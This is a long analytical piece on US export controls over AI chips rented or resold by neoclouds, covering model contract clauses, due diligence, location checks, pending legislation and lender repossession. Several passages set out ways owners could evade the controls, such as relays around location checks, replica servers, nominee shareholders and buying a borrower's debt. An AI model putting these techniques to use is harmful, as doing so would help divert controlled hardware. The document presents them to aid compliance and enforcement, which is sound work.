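> **Identity.** Before giving a customer access, the Buyer will identify the customer, its headquarters and ultimate parent, and anyone for whom the customer will use the Goods. **Limit.** Unless a US licence allows more, customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country may together have access to no more than 10,000,000 TPP at any time, across all the Buyer's sites. The schedule states the TPP of each chip. **Subletting.** No customer may let another party run its own programs on the Goods without written consent from the Buyer and the Seller. **Logs and audit.** The Buyer will record which customer had access to which chips, and when, and will keep the records for five years. The Seller may appoint an independent auditor to compare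 them with the Buyer's contracts, invoices and bank receipts. **Suspension.** The Buyer will cut off a customer within 24 hours if the customer gave false information, if its access breaches the limit, or if it lacks a required licence. **Notice.** The Buyer will give ten business days' notice before it adds or replaces a customer with access to more than 1,000,000 TPP, and will report any change in a customer's ultimate parent within three business days of learning of it. **Customer contracts.** The Buyer will include matching terms in every customer contract.

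The limit is lower than the legal threshold so that a counting mistake or an extra rack doesn't immediately cause a violation. The contract states it in TPP because a limit on the number of chips would become too loose if the neocloud replaced H100s with B300s. It also applies at every moment, which prevents a tenant from using twice the permitted capacity for half the time.

Subletting is a simple way to hide a customer. A Singapore company with no Chinese owners could rent 1,000 H100s and give the login details to a company in Hangzhou. The subletting clause prohibits this, but it allows the tenant to sell a finished product, such as a translation service, because the product's users can't run their own programs on the chips. A tenant that trains models to order for a Chinese client would fall under the identity clause instead.

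The logs record who had access but not what the customer computed. A tenant claiming the recommender exemption should therefore also certify which servers do the exempt work and keep them separate from the rest. An auditor could then check whether those servers still run the recommendation system. A neocloud can falsify its own logs, so the auditor also needs outside evidence, such as payments that don't match the recorded customers.

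The tenant's contract, as well as the manufacturer's, has to provide for suspension. Otherwise a neocloud that cuts off a paying tenant may owe it damages, which a company short of cash can't afford. The neocloud also has a strong reason to leave the servers on if it has already spent a tenant's advance payment for a year of computing and can't refund it. The contract could require the neocloud to keep a restricted tenant's advance in a separate account and draw on it month by month.

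Requiring notice gives the manufacturer a chance to object before remote access begins. Baker McKenzie advises operators to reassess their duties when they take on clients, add capacity or change their services. Operators should also do so when a tenant's ownership changes, because a Beijing investor could buy a Singapore tenant without altering the rental contract.

These terms can disadvantage the manufacturer, because once it has the customer list, it may know enough to need a licence for its next shipment. Some sellers may therefore prefer to learn less, although ignoring warning signs would not protect them.

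### A replacement tenant from Hangzhou

Suppose the Malaysian neocloud has 180 servers with eight H100s each, about 22.8 million TPP in total. Its tenant, which paid $30 million a year, leaves. Running the servers costs $6 million a year, and the next loan payment is $18.9 million. Other lawful tenants offer only $100,000 a year per server, or $18 million for all 180.

A Singapore company then offers to match the old rent of about $167,000 per server. It has a local office and directors, but ownership records show that its parent company is in Hangzhou. The neocloud can rent some servers to this company and the rest to others. Its earnings depend on which limit it follows.

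| Limit | Servers for the Chinese-owned tenant | Rent after running costs ($m) | Shortfall on the loan payment ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unlawful without a licence) | 180 | 24.0 | None |
| Section 744.24 | 94 | 18.3 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia's 49%, by number of GPUs | 88 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Model clause, 10 million TPP | 78 | 17.2 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia's 49%, by revenue | 65 | 16.3 | 2.6 |
| No Chinese tenants at all | 0 | 12.0 | 6.9 |

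If it stays within the law, the neocloud falls $600,000 short of its loan payment. It might persuade its lender to wait for the rest, or find slightly better offers for the other servers. If the seller forbids all Chinese tenants, the shortfall grows to $6.9 million, which the neocloud is much less likely to cover.

If the neocloud cheated, it would start by renting the Hangzhou-owned company 104 servers instead of 94, because the rent would then cover the payment. Ten extra servers are hard to notice from outside, and the neocloud could tell itself that it would soon take them back. Logs that list each chip's serial number would reveal the excess if someone read them.

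If the neocloud has B300s instead of H100s, it can lawfully rent only 27 servers to the tenant. At the same hypothetical rents, it would fall $5.1 million short. An owner of newer hardware can therefore lawfully earn less from Chinese customers.

The neocloud could apply for a licence to rent out all 180 servers, but the loan payment may come due before BIS decides. The neocloud should also check whether the change of tenant counts as an in-country transfer, which would need a licence under the separate November requirement for Malaysia. The example assumes it does not.

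Under the model terms, the neocloud would have to name the Hangzhou parent and wait ten business days before giving access. That delay would cost about $500,000 in rent on 78 idle servers if it lasts 14 calendar days, or about $640,000 if public holidays extend it to 18. The manufacturer should therefore answer sooner if it can.

### Disputes over the rule and the clauses

Morrison Foerster considers several of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese tenants significant but open to challenge. The disagreement may partly concern the 2023 headquarters requirement. The original shipments needed a licence if the servers' real end user was a Chinese tenant that rented a whole data centre. BIS's own definition suggests that the end user was instead the neocloud, in which case the shipments generally did not need one.

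Whether past rentals to Chinese tenants were legal affects what an owner can do with its servers now. Under General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, nobody may sell, finance or service an item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. According to Baker McKenzie, the May 2026 guidance seems to exempt "bona fide" operators, but BIS can withdraw the exemption at any time. A contract should therefore ask an owner to list its past Chinese tenants. Asking it to guarantee that every earlier rental was legal would be less useful, because an honest owner could not safely sign such a guarantee.

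Operators in South-East Asia have a more immediate complaint, because they built data centres for customers whom BIS allowed them to serve at the time, and some now have stranded chips and falling rents. Udinmwen reported that cloud providers expected even Nvidia's partial limit to hurt their business. The counterargument is that a company in Hangzhou gets much the same benefit from 10,000 rented chips as from 10,000 smuggled ones, so a control on shipments alone had limited value. This supports a limit on large rentals, but gives little support to sellers who refuse even a rental of 50 chips.

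According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. This gives Malaysia a reason to check data-centre tenants itself, which could make the contract clauses easier to enforce but would also raise operators' costs.

China has threatened countermeasures over the rule. Asked about Nvidia's earlier limit, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said China hoped for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" business environment. Operators could face lawsuits, because China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. A clause tied to US licence requirements is easier to defend than a ban on all Chinese customers, since it allows small rentals and licensed ones.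 An operator with assets in China would still be at risk.

Tenants may object to having their names and plans disclosed. A list of each customer's capacity needs could reveal that a company is about to train a new model. Nvidia also invests in some neoclouds, so competing neoclouds may not want to give it this information. An independent auditor can solve much of the problem by reviewing the full records and telling the manufacturer only the restricted tenants' names and total TPP. The manufacturer would still need other names if it had a specific reason for suspicion.

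The hardest problem is finding out who is behind a tenant. A start-up may have moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore while most of its engineers stayed in China. A fund with many investors may have no obvious ultimate parent. A determined customer can use a nominee shareholder, who owns the company only on paper, and pay through another firm, and no identity clause can reliably uncover this.

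Payment records, login locations, and the tenant's ability to afford its contract are better clues, but each has weaknesses. Users can disguise their location with a virtual private network, and an engineer in China may work for an American company. Still, a neocloud should ask a new Singapore firm with three employees and a $30 million computing contract where its money comes from. A neocloud that badly needs the $30 million has a reason not to ask, so the manufacturer's auditor should also see the payment records.

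### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could require licences for remote access, as it can for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it was still pending in the Senate in early December 2026. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

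Section 744.24 is already in force, but it does not seem to require a licence when a neocloud rents out servers in Ohio to a Chinese company, because the servers never leave the United States. The bill would let BIS close this gap. It would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for regulating rentals if an operator challenged the November rule in court.

The Act would not impose a new limit until BIS wrote regulations. Section 744.24 is an interim rule, so it could also change, and Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. A three-year rental contract signed in December 2026 could outlast the current threshold. The contract's TPP limit should fall automatically if BIS lowers the threshold, and the neocloud should be able to reduce a tenant's capacity without paying damages.

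## Investigating the consignee before and after delivery

A manufacturer that badly wants an order may avoid asking about the neocloud placing it, just as the neocloud may avoid asking about its tenant. Limits on resale and remote access are of little use to a manufacturer that doesn't know who holds its servers, where they are and who uses them. The manufacturer can learn much of this before the first shipment, while the buyer still needs its cooperation, but after delivery it has only the rights it wrote into the contract.

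### What to ask before the first shipment

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a list of red flags and due-diligence steps for advanced chips. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) reproduces the list in full. BIS expects suppliers to take the steps for new customers and for companies that rent out computing power, even if nothing looks suspicious. The table applies the list to the Malaysian neocloud's order for 180 servers and adds a question about money.

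| Question | Evidence | Official guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company exist as described? | Registry extract, a visit to its office | Red flags for a virtual office, little presence online, or an address shared with a listed party |
| Who is its ultimate parent? | Group chart, the parent's own filings | Red flag if the customer won't disclose it |
| Which people own or control it? | Shareholder and director records | Due-diligence step on ownership |
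| What has it bought before? | Accounts, past orders | Red flags for no advanced chips before October 2022, or a sharp rise since |
| Where will the servers run? | Signed lease, the operator's confirmation | Red flag if the address is unknown |
| Can the site run them? | Power and cooling figures from the operator or utility | Red flag if the data centre can't confirm this |
| Who is paying? | Bank records, loan agreement, tenants' advances | Not in the 2025 list |
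| Who will rent the servers? | Customer list with parents and capacity | Red flag if the company can't confirm that no user has its headquarters in China |

A buyer can forge most of these documents, so the manufacturer should confirm the important ones with someone other than the buyer. BIS recommends a written statement from the data centre that the customer may operate there and that the site can run the servers. It describes a visit by the supplier or an independent auditor as best practice. The 180 servers would draw up to 1.8 megawatts before cooling, so the manufacturer can check whether an operator in Johor Bahru has that much power to spare.

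BIS also advises extra scrutiny of data centres above 10 megawatts, but that figure predates section 744.24 and is now too high. Ten megawatts could power about 980 eight-GPU H100 servers, while just 95 of these servers, drawing less than 1 megawatt in total, are enough to exceed the section's threshold for Chinese tenants.

Some red flags are much better evidence of diversion than others. Having bought no advanced chips before October 2022 is a red flag, but few neoclouds had, so it applies to honest start-ups as well as smugglers. Suppose 2% of buyers intend to divert, and the flag applies to 90% of them and to half of the honest buyers. A buyer with the flag then has only a 3.5% chance of being a diverter (0.018 ÷ 0.508). If 60% of diverters but only 2% of honest buyers can't show they have enough power for their order, failing that check alone raises the chance from 2% to 38%. These percentages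 are invented, but they show why a supplier with a small compliance team should check the buyer's power supply first.

BIS does not appear to have replaced the list by early December 2026. Its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies did not change the red flags. The November rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers' ownership. It also amends part 732 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contains BIS's general know-your-customer guidance, so suppliers should check the current text of that part.

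The November rule has also made parts of the 2025 list out of date. The list's warning signs include a buyer's address in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, but omit Malaysia and the four other countries for which licences are now needed. The list also covers whether a neocloud has any Chinese users, but a supplier now needs to know how much computing power those users have.

### Financial checks that export screening leaves out

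Export screening tests whether a customer is who it claims to be, but seldom whether it can pay its debts. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that exporters often collect financial statements, but mainly to confirm that the customer is not a front company. Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter checks for risky buyers, which cover ownership, directors, intended use and server location, but not debts.

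| Warning sign | Does official guidance mention it? |
|---|---|
| Large order from a new or thinly funded company | Partly: recent incorporation and a jump in purchases, but not the company's capital |
| Missed payments | No |
| Equipment pledged to a lender | No |
| Sudden loss of a main customer | No |

The argument for the unofficial checks is inferred from the pressures on neoclouds and the economics of diversion. No published study appears to have tested whether these checks predict diversion.

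A thinly funded buyer is the easiest to spot before a sale. Suppose a company with $500,000 of capital orders the 180 servers for $100 million. Even if a bank lends 70%, the company must find another $30 million, 60 times its capital. If an investor provides the money, the manufacturer should add that investor to the ownership check. If a tenant pays in advance, the tenant may be the real buyer, as prosecutors allege in several of the smuggling cases. BIS's older guidance for exporters of all kinds lists as a warning sign a customer who offers cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance.

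Most neoclouds borrow against their chips, and a careful lender will count the servers, so a pledge alone is not a bad sign. The manufacturer should worry if an owner has pledged the same serial numbers twice or granted a new charge to an unknown lender. Companies in Malaysia and Singapore must register most charges over their assets, and anyone can search the registers for a fee.

Missed rent deserves particular attention because an evicted neocloud has to move its servers. The manufacturer needs the buyer's permission to ask the landlord and the bank about payments.

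Losing a main customer is common and usually innocent. Many owners in South-East Asia lost Chinese tenants in November 2026 because the owners obeyed the new rule. A manufacturer that refused to deal with all of them would push some towards unknown brokers, so the sensible response is to count the servers and ask about the owner's plans. But a neocloud that orders more servers just after losing its tenant needs to explain who they are for.

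These checks have to continue after the sale, because a neocloud can lose its tenant and its loan without any change in its ownership or address.

### The January 2026 rule as a model

The nearest official model for a consignee's duties is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It covers chips exported from the United States to China and Macau that have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS normally presumes that it will refuse a licence, but it considers the application case by case if the exporter supplies a set of certifications.

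The exporter signs the certifications, but much of the information can come only from the ultimate consignee. The consignee must describe how it screens its customers, and the exporter passes this description to BIS. If the consignee rents out computing power, the exporter must list every intended remote user that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not access the chips remotely.

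The restrictions extend to what customers make with the chips. Without BIS's agreement, a consignee that rents out computing may not transfer model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to anyone not named in the licence application. It also may not give prohibited parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. A contract that controls only the servers would not address either restriction.

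The exporter must also describe the consignee's physical security. Before each shipment, an independent US laboratory tests a sample of the chips to confirm their performance. The laboratory must not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or a Chinese parent company.

The rule therefore has stricter requirements for the chip and the names of its users than for what happens after delivery. An outside laboratory checks the hardware, but the consignee describes its own security. BIS may confirm the certifications by any method, but the rule doesn't require scheduled inspections, a count of the chips after delivery, or any information about the consignee's finances. BIS estimated that 100 additional applications a year would add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes each, which leaves little time for investigation.

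The Malaysian neocloud could not use this route to sell its servers to China, because BIS still applies a presumption of denial to reexports from third countries. The manufacturer can nevertheless adopt the rule's customer list and access limits, and add inspections, which the rule lacks.

### Turning the investigation into clauses

The following terms would suit the manufacturer's sale to the neocloud. The wording is illustrative.

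> **Cooperation.** The Buyer will answer the Seller's written questions about the Goods, their users and the Buyer's owners within five business days. **Documents.** On request, the Buyer will produce the leases, utility bills, customer contracts, bank receipts and loan agreements that relate to the Goods. **Visits.** On 24 hours' notice, the Seller's auditor may enter any site that holds the Goods, up to four times a year and at any time while a red flag is open. The Buyer will obtain the site operator's consent to these visits before delivery. **Counts.** At least twice a year, the auditor will choose servers at random, see them running and compare the serial numbers of their GPUs with the schedule. **Location.** The Buyer will keep the location software named in the schedule running on every GPU that supports it, and will explain any gap in its reports longer than 24 hours. **Holds.**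 The Seller will make no further shipment while a red flag is open. Only the Seller's compliance department may close a red flag, and it must record the reason. If a red flag stays open for 30 days, the Buyer may cancel the undelivered order and recover its deposit.

Because the neocloud rents its space, an auditor with a contractual right to inspect could still be refused entry without the site operator's consent. The neocloud should get that consent in its lease, since a landlord who is owed rent may be unwilling to give it later.

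The auditor needs to see the servers running because the indictment in the Super Micro case alleges the use of replicas. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it also alleges that a defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. They recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, check them on arrival and look for tampered labels. A cryptographic reply from a working chip would be stronger evidence than a label, though it takes longer to obtain.

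Checking a random sample of servers can reveal a large theft. If ten of the 180 servers are missing, an auditor who checks 37 at random has about a 91% chance of noticing. If only one is missing, the chance is 21%. A full count of 180 servers is feasible, so the manufacturer should insist on one when the neocloud is in financial trouble.

Holding further shipments works best on a buyer that still wants to grow. The condition that only the compliance department can close a red flag responds to the allegation that Super Micro's sales executives worked to lift holds on a large customer. The refund is needed because a neocloud may have paid much of its cash in advance, and a hold that traps the money could make it insolvent. The manufacturer should return the deposit only to the account that paid it, so that a refund can't help someone hide where the money came from.

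### Why an unused right can hurt the supplier

Suppose the neocloud's location reports stop in March. The manufacturer could send an auditor within 24 hours, but it doesn't, and in April it ships another 20 servers. If the first 180 are later found in Shenzhen, investigators will have the contract, a record of the missed reports and the date of the April shipment.

Deliberately avoiding the facts, which BIS calls "self-blinding", can count as knowledge under the EAR. The right to inspect makes it harder for the manufacturer to argue that it had no way to find out. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS could also treat a company's failure to update its policies to match the 2025 list as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

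The manufacturer's risk lies mainly in later transactions. If it had no reason for suspicion when it sold the first 180 servers, discovering in March that they were diverted doesn't change what it knew at the time of the sale. But it could be liable for the April shipment, or for repairing servers it knows were diverted.

A supplier that sees a red flag must resolve it or stop shipping whether or not it has a right to inspect, so leaving that right out of the contract would not remove the duty. An unused right does not amount to knowledge when there was no warning sign. No court appears to have decided how much an unused right matters in cases between these two. A manufacturer is probably safer promising two inspections a year and carrying out both than reserving the right to twelve and making none. It also needs someone to read the reports it receives.

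### What inspectors can verify now

Avellar and Grunewald assessed ten methods that regulators or companies could implement within about a year. The table groups the methods by effectiveness ratings, which are based on the authors' judgement, not on tests.

| Method | Rating | How an owner might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Replicas and false labels |
| Random requests to return named chips | High | Swapped serial numbers |
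| Location check by response delay | High | Relays, or control of the checking server |
| Live video from fixed cameras or a guided walk-through | Medium | Synthetic video |
| Stricter customer checks, and audits of those checks | Medium | Hidden owners, unreported customers |
| Audit of computing supplied to tenants | Medium | Rentals from several providers |
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Forged papers |
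| Comparing a customer's stated use with its business | Low | A plausible front company |

The high rating for inspections is hard to reconcile with the Super Micro allegations unless inspectors switch the machines on. Inspections also tend to confirm what an owner has declared. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of Iraq, where international inspectors concentrated on known nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme.

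A return request would avoid the need for a visit. BIS would pick a serial number, and the owner would have to send that chip by an established courier to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. Removing one chip is a small burden. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre found that engineers replaced about 0.45% of them a year, or nine in every 2,000, while CNAS's sampling plan would request only about one in 2,000. (The replacement rate is far below the 9% annual failure rate used earlier, possibly because engineers can fix many faults without changing the chip, or because some machines are used more heavily than others.) The scheme would need a register of chips and their owners, and embassy staff who can recognise a fake.

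Government checks are too few to replace private ones. The most recent total given above, about 1,000 in 2021, covered everything BIS controls, and the agency does not appear to publish a separate figure for AI chips. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think the agency would still be short of resources. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors. No such accreditation system exists yet, so a manufacturer has to judge for itself whether an auditor is competent and independent.

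Inspectors can also check who is using the servers, though with less confidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud companies' billing and allocation records as ready for use. Software can identify AI training from power and network data with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. A tenant that claims section 744.24's exemption for recommender systems would have an obvious reason to disguise its work.

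### Software and chips that report their location

A location check by response delay relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so:

**greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A reply within 1 millisecond proves that the chip is within 100 km of the server. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip is in or near Johor Bahru. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

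Network equipment also delays replies from chips at the approved site by varying amounts, and the checker has to allow for the slow ones. Each extra millisecond allowed means a chip could be about 100 km farther away without being detected. An owner could leave a relay at the approved site and forward messages over a fast private line to a chip somewhere else.

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the on-chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the checking servers. For 100,000 chips, the higher annual figure works out to $125 per chip per year, a tiny fraction of the price of a B300.

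Engineers have built a basic location check for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing one based on how long signals take to reach its own servers. Nvidia's check would reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300. Operators choose whether to install Nvidia's existing fleet-management software and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can also disable or remove it. A contract can partly offset this weakness by requiring the owner to keep the software running and by treating an unexplained gap in its reports as a red flag.

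However, a chip's failure to respond is ambiguous when its owner is in financial distress. A chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection, and an owner that has lost its tenant may well switch its servers off to save electricity. The software can't distinguish servers in storage from servers being shipped to China, so the manufacturer would need to send someone to look.

Rajaraman and colleagues propose a more tamper-resistant system that puts a 5G radio inside the same package as the GPU, so that the reply never passes through equipment the owner controls. In their simulations, ordinary 5G exposed every relayed reply only when the chip was about 2,000 km away, while a low-latency version did so from 300 km. The low-latency version cut the variation in honest reply times from 39 milliseconds to 2.6. The difference in range could matter in Bangkok, which is about 1,700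 km from Shenzhen.

Even that system would reject about one honest reply in 1,000, so permanently disabling a chip after one failure would break honest owners' machines. The proposal would suspend a chip until its next successful check and flag it only after nine failures in 1,000 attempts. An honest chip would fail that often in about one in a million sets of 1,000 attempts. Nobody has built the system, its simulation had one chip per radio cell, and servers already in data centres don't have the radio it needs.

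Location checks also can't detect remote access. If the neocloud rents its servers in Johor Bahru to a company in Hangzhou, the checks will still correctly show every chip in Johor Bahru.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of verification mandatory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips that can reveal diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In July, Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and related chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 8 December it was not yet law, but the House's defence bill also contained it and Congress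 was on course to pass the measures within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lets Commerce choose among on-site audits, certifications by US-headquartered companies that keep control of their chips, location checks based on response delay, and other methods. The committee's March 2026 version gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

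Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner could predict and prepare for. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and Commerce could address it by requiring visits at random times, as a private contract already can.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 prototype supports Foster's account that chips can report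 a location, but it doesn't show how often a determined smuggler could fool them.

Cost is a weaker objection to software than to inspections. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates federal spending at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That excludes companies' costs, and frequent site visits would be expensive, especially for small neoclouds.

Owners may also dislike a foreign supplier or government knowing where their chips are. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. A delay measurement reveals far less than an auditor could learn from customer contracts, since it gives only a chip's rough position and nothing about the work running on it. A central register of owners would be more sensitive, because it could show competitors or spies who was building a large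 cluster.

The CAIS Action Fund also argues that better tracking would let BIS approve more exports. That could help a distressed owner if BIS were willing to license a resale faster when both seller and buyer agreed to location checks.

But the Act could make older servers harder to sell. The March text covers chip exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it seems to include second-hand sales. If the Malaysian neocloud sold its H100s after the deadline, the chips might need a mechanism they lacked when new. A software update or an on-site audit could satisfy the requirement, but the neocloud would have to arrange it before its next loan payment.

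## Lenders, repossession and whether the clauses survive insolvency

If the Malaysian neocloud can't sell its servers before its next loan payment is due, it defaults, and its lender gains some control over where the servers go. The lender may have no contract with the manufacturer. Unless a court stops it, the lender can try to seize the servers, find another company to run them or sell them.

Three years into its loan, the neocloud owes $32.4 million on 180 servers worth about $28.2 million. The table shows what happens to the servers from the missed $18.9 million payment to a sale, assuming they stay in Malaysia.

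| Step | Who controls the servers | Export rule | Contract terms that still bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | The neocloud | No transfer, but section 744.24 still limits Chinese tenants | All of them, including the duty to report the missed payment |
| Lender declares a default | The neocloud, though the lender may control its bank accounts | As above | The neocloud's promises; the lender owes only what it signed |
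| Lender appoints a receiver | The receiver, usually in the neocloud's name | Probably no transfer if the same company runs the servers for the same work | The neocloud's promises, though the receiver may decide to break them |
| Lender brings in a new operator | The operator | In-country transfer; needs a licence unless the operator or its ultimate parent has a US headquarters | Only terms the lender or operator has signed |
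| Court-supervised rescue | The existing managers or a court appointee | The filing itself is not a transfer | The neocloud's promises, unless the court lets it drop them |
| Sale to a new user | The buyer | In-country transfer, with the same US exclusion | Only terms the buyer accepts or the court orders |

A lender may go straight from default to a sale, and a court filing can come before or after a repossession.

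### What a lender can seize and run

In the United States, Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a secured lender seize equipment after a default without going to court, as long as the lender doesn't breach the peace. The lender can also disable the equipment and sell it from the borrower's premises. This helps with export control because the servers can stay in place until the lender has checked the buyer. The sale must be commercially reasonable, but that should not force a lender to accept a bid that export law forbids.

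Malaysian law generally governs how the lender enforces its security over servers in Johor Bahru. The lender will usually hold a debenture, a charge over the company's assets that lets it appoint a receiver and manager, who takes over running those assets from the directors.

Lenders can seize a cluster more easily than they can run it. McNulty reports that a $5 billion debt facility signed in June 2025 gave lenders to the AI developer xAI the right to take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until the loan was repaid. Fortune (2025) described the debt as a mix of term loans and secured notes, but no published account other than McNulty's appears to confirm the takeover right. The facility has probably ended, since Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that xAI and its sister company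 X planned to repay their debt in full.

Anthropic later rented Colossus as an outside tenant for a reported $1.25 billion a month, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Colossus has more than 220,000 GPUs, so the rent comes to about $7.80 per GPU per hour. Four months' rent, before running costs, would equal the whole $5 billion loan. But Anthropic committed to only 180 days, and the rent was for a working site with power and engineers. McNulty doubts that lenders would want to exercise such a right, because those engineers could leave.

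The Malaysian neocloud's lender would be in a weaker position because the servers are in someone else's building. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) says that lenders still seek step-in rights, which let them take over a borrower's contracts, and the right to replace a party that fails. Without such rights against the landlord and the tenants, the lender could own 180 servers that it can't switch on or earn rent from.

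### When repossession needs a licence

Registering a charge over the servers is not an in-country transfer, because the end user and end use stay the same. Locking them in a Malaysian warehouse probably isn't one either, because nobody is using them, though BIS does not appear to have ruled on this. If the lender hires a local company to run them, there is a new end user and the November licence requirement applies. Moving them to a warehouse in Singapore is a reexport, even if only for storage.

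BIS enforces the rules on in-country transfers. In January 2026, a European company paid $1.5 million to settle a case in which its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List, according to Morrison Foerster.

If the lender is the Kuala Lumpur subsidiary of a Beijing bank, it can lend money and hold a charge over the servers, but it would need a licence to take and run them. Hogan Lovells points out that the headquarters requirement also covers transfers within a country. The bank could more safely collect the cash after letting an independent receiver sell the servers to a lawful buyer.

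In large loans, the party that holds the security is separate from the lenders. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for a loan of up to $3.1 billion, names U.S. Bank Trust Company as collateral agent for a group that includes American, Japanese, French and German banks. If one of these banks sold its share to a Chinese bank, the collateral agent would stay the same. But a majority of lenders can normally instruct the agent, so a restricted buyer could gain influence by acquiring enough of the debt.

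Buying the debt may be easier than buying the servers. If the neocloud's lender sold the $32.4 million loan at 80 cents on the dollar, a fund owned by a Hangzhou company could buy it for $25.9 million and get the first claim on $28.2 million of servers. Selling the loan moves no controlled item, so it would not normally need an export licence. The fund would need a licence to take the servers for its own use, but by then it could be choosing the receiver and influencing the sale.

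### A lender's own exposure

General Prohibition 10 bans dealing in items linked to a known export violation, including one that is about to occur. The ban covers storing and transporting the items. BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) confirms that it applies to lenders of any nationality, wherever they are.

BIS recommends that banks screen customers before taking them on, review transactions afterwards for red flags, and screen cross-border payments linked to exports against certain lists in real time. Beyond that list screening, it doesn't generally expect banks to check every payment for export violations as it happens. Red flags include a customer who won't identify end users or owners, and a last-minute change that routes a payment away from a country of concern. A bank that can't resolve a red flag should refuse further transactions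 with the parties involved.

A bank can't confirm with BIS that its borrower has a licence, because the agency doesn't disclose this to third parties. BIS advises banks to ask the borrower for a copy. A bank that has the application number can also track the application online.

Morrison Foerster adds two warning signs for lenders: payments from a company that isn't the listed end user, and large cross-border payments by a company formed shortly after a new export control. A lender that controls the neocloud's bank account is well placed to notice the first sign. For example, if a Singapore tenant's rent arrives from Hong Kong, the lender may learn of a hidden user before the manufacturer does.

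A lender that discovers a past violation after repossession may be unable to sell the servers, even to an American buyer, until BIS gives permission. Suppose its receiver finds that the neocloud rented all 180 servers to a Hangzhou company without the necessary licence. The lender now has the knowledge that triggers General Prohibition 10. The 2024 guidance warns that BIS does not generally authorise transactions that the prohibition covers. It doesn't say whether a lender may keep collecting instalments on a loan it has already made.

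### Three bids for the servers

Assume that the receiver's records are clean and three companies bid. The prices are invented.

| Bidder | Price per server | Total ($m) | Licence needed? | Lender's loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer with a US headquarters | $150,000 | 27.0 | No, if the seller files the reports | 5.4 |
| Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur | $165,000 | 29.7 | Yes | 2.7, before any delay |
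| Kuala Lumpur company with a Hangzhou parent | $200,000 | 36.0 | Yes, and BIS would probably refuse | None |

The Malaysian bid is $2.7 million higher than the dealer's $27 million, but the wait for a licence could erase that difference. If the servers lose 34% of their value a year, or about 3.5% a month, and the bidder cuts its price to match, its bid falls below the dealer's after about 82 days, even before storage costs. An executive order gives US agencies 90 days to resolve a licence application, and that period can be paused while they wait for information.

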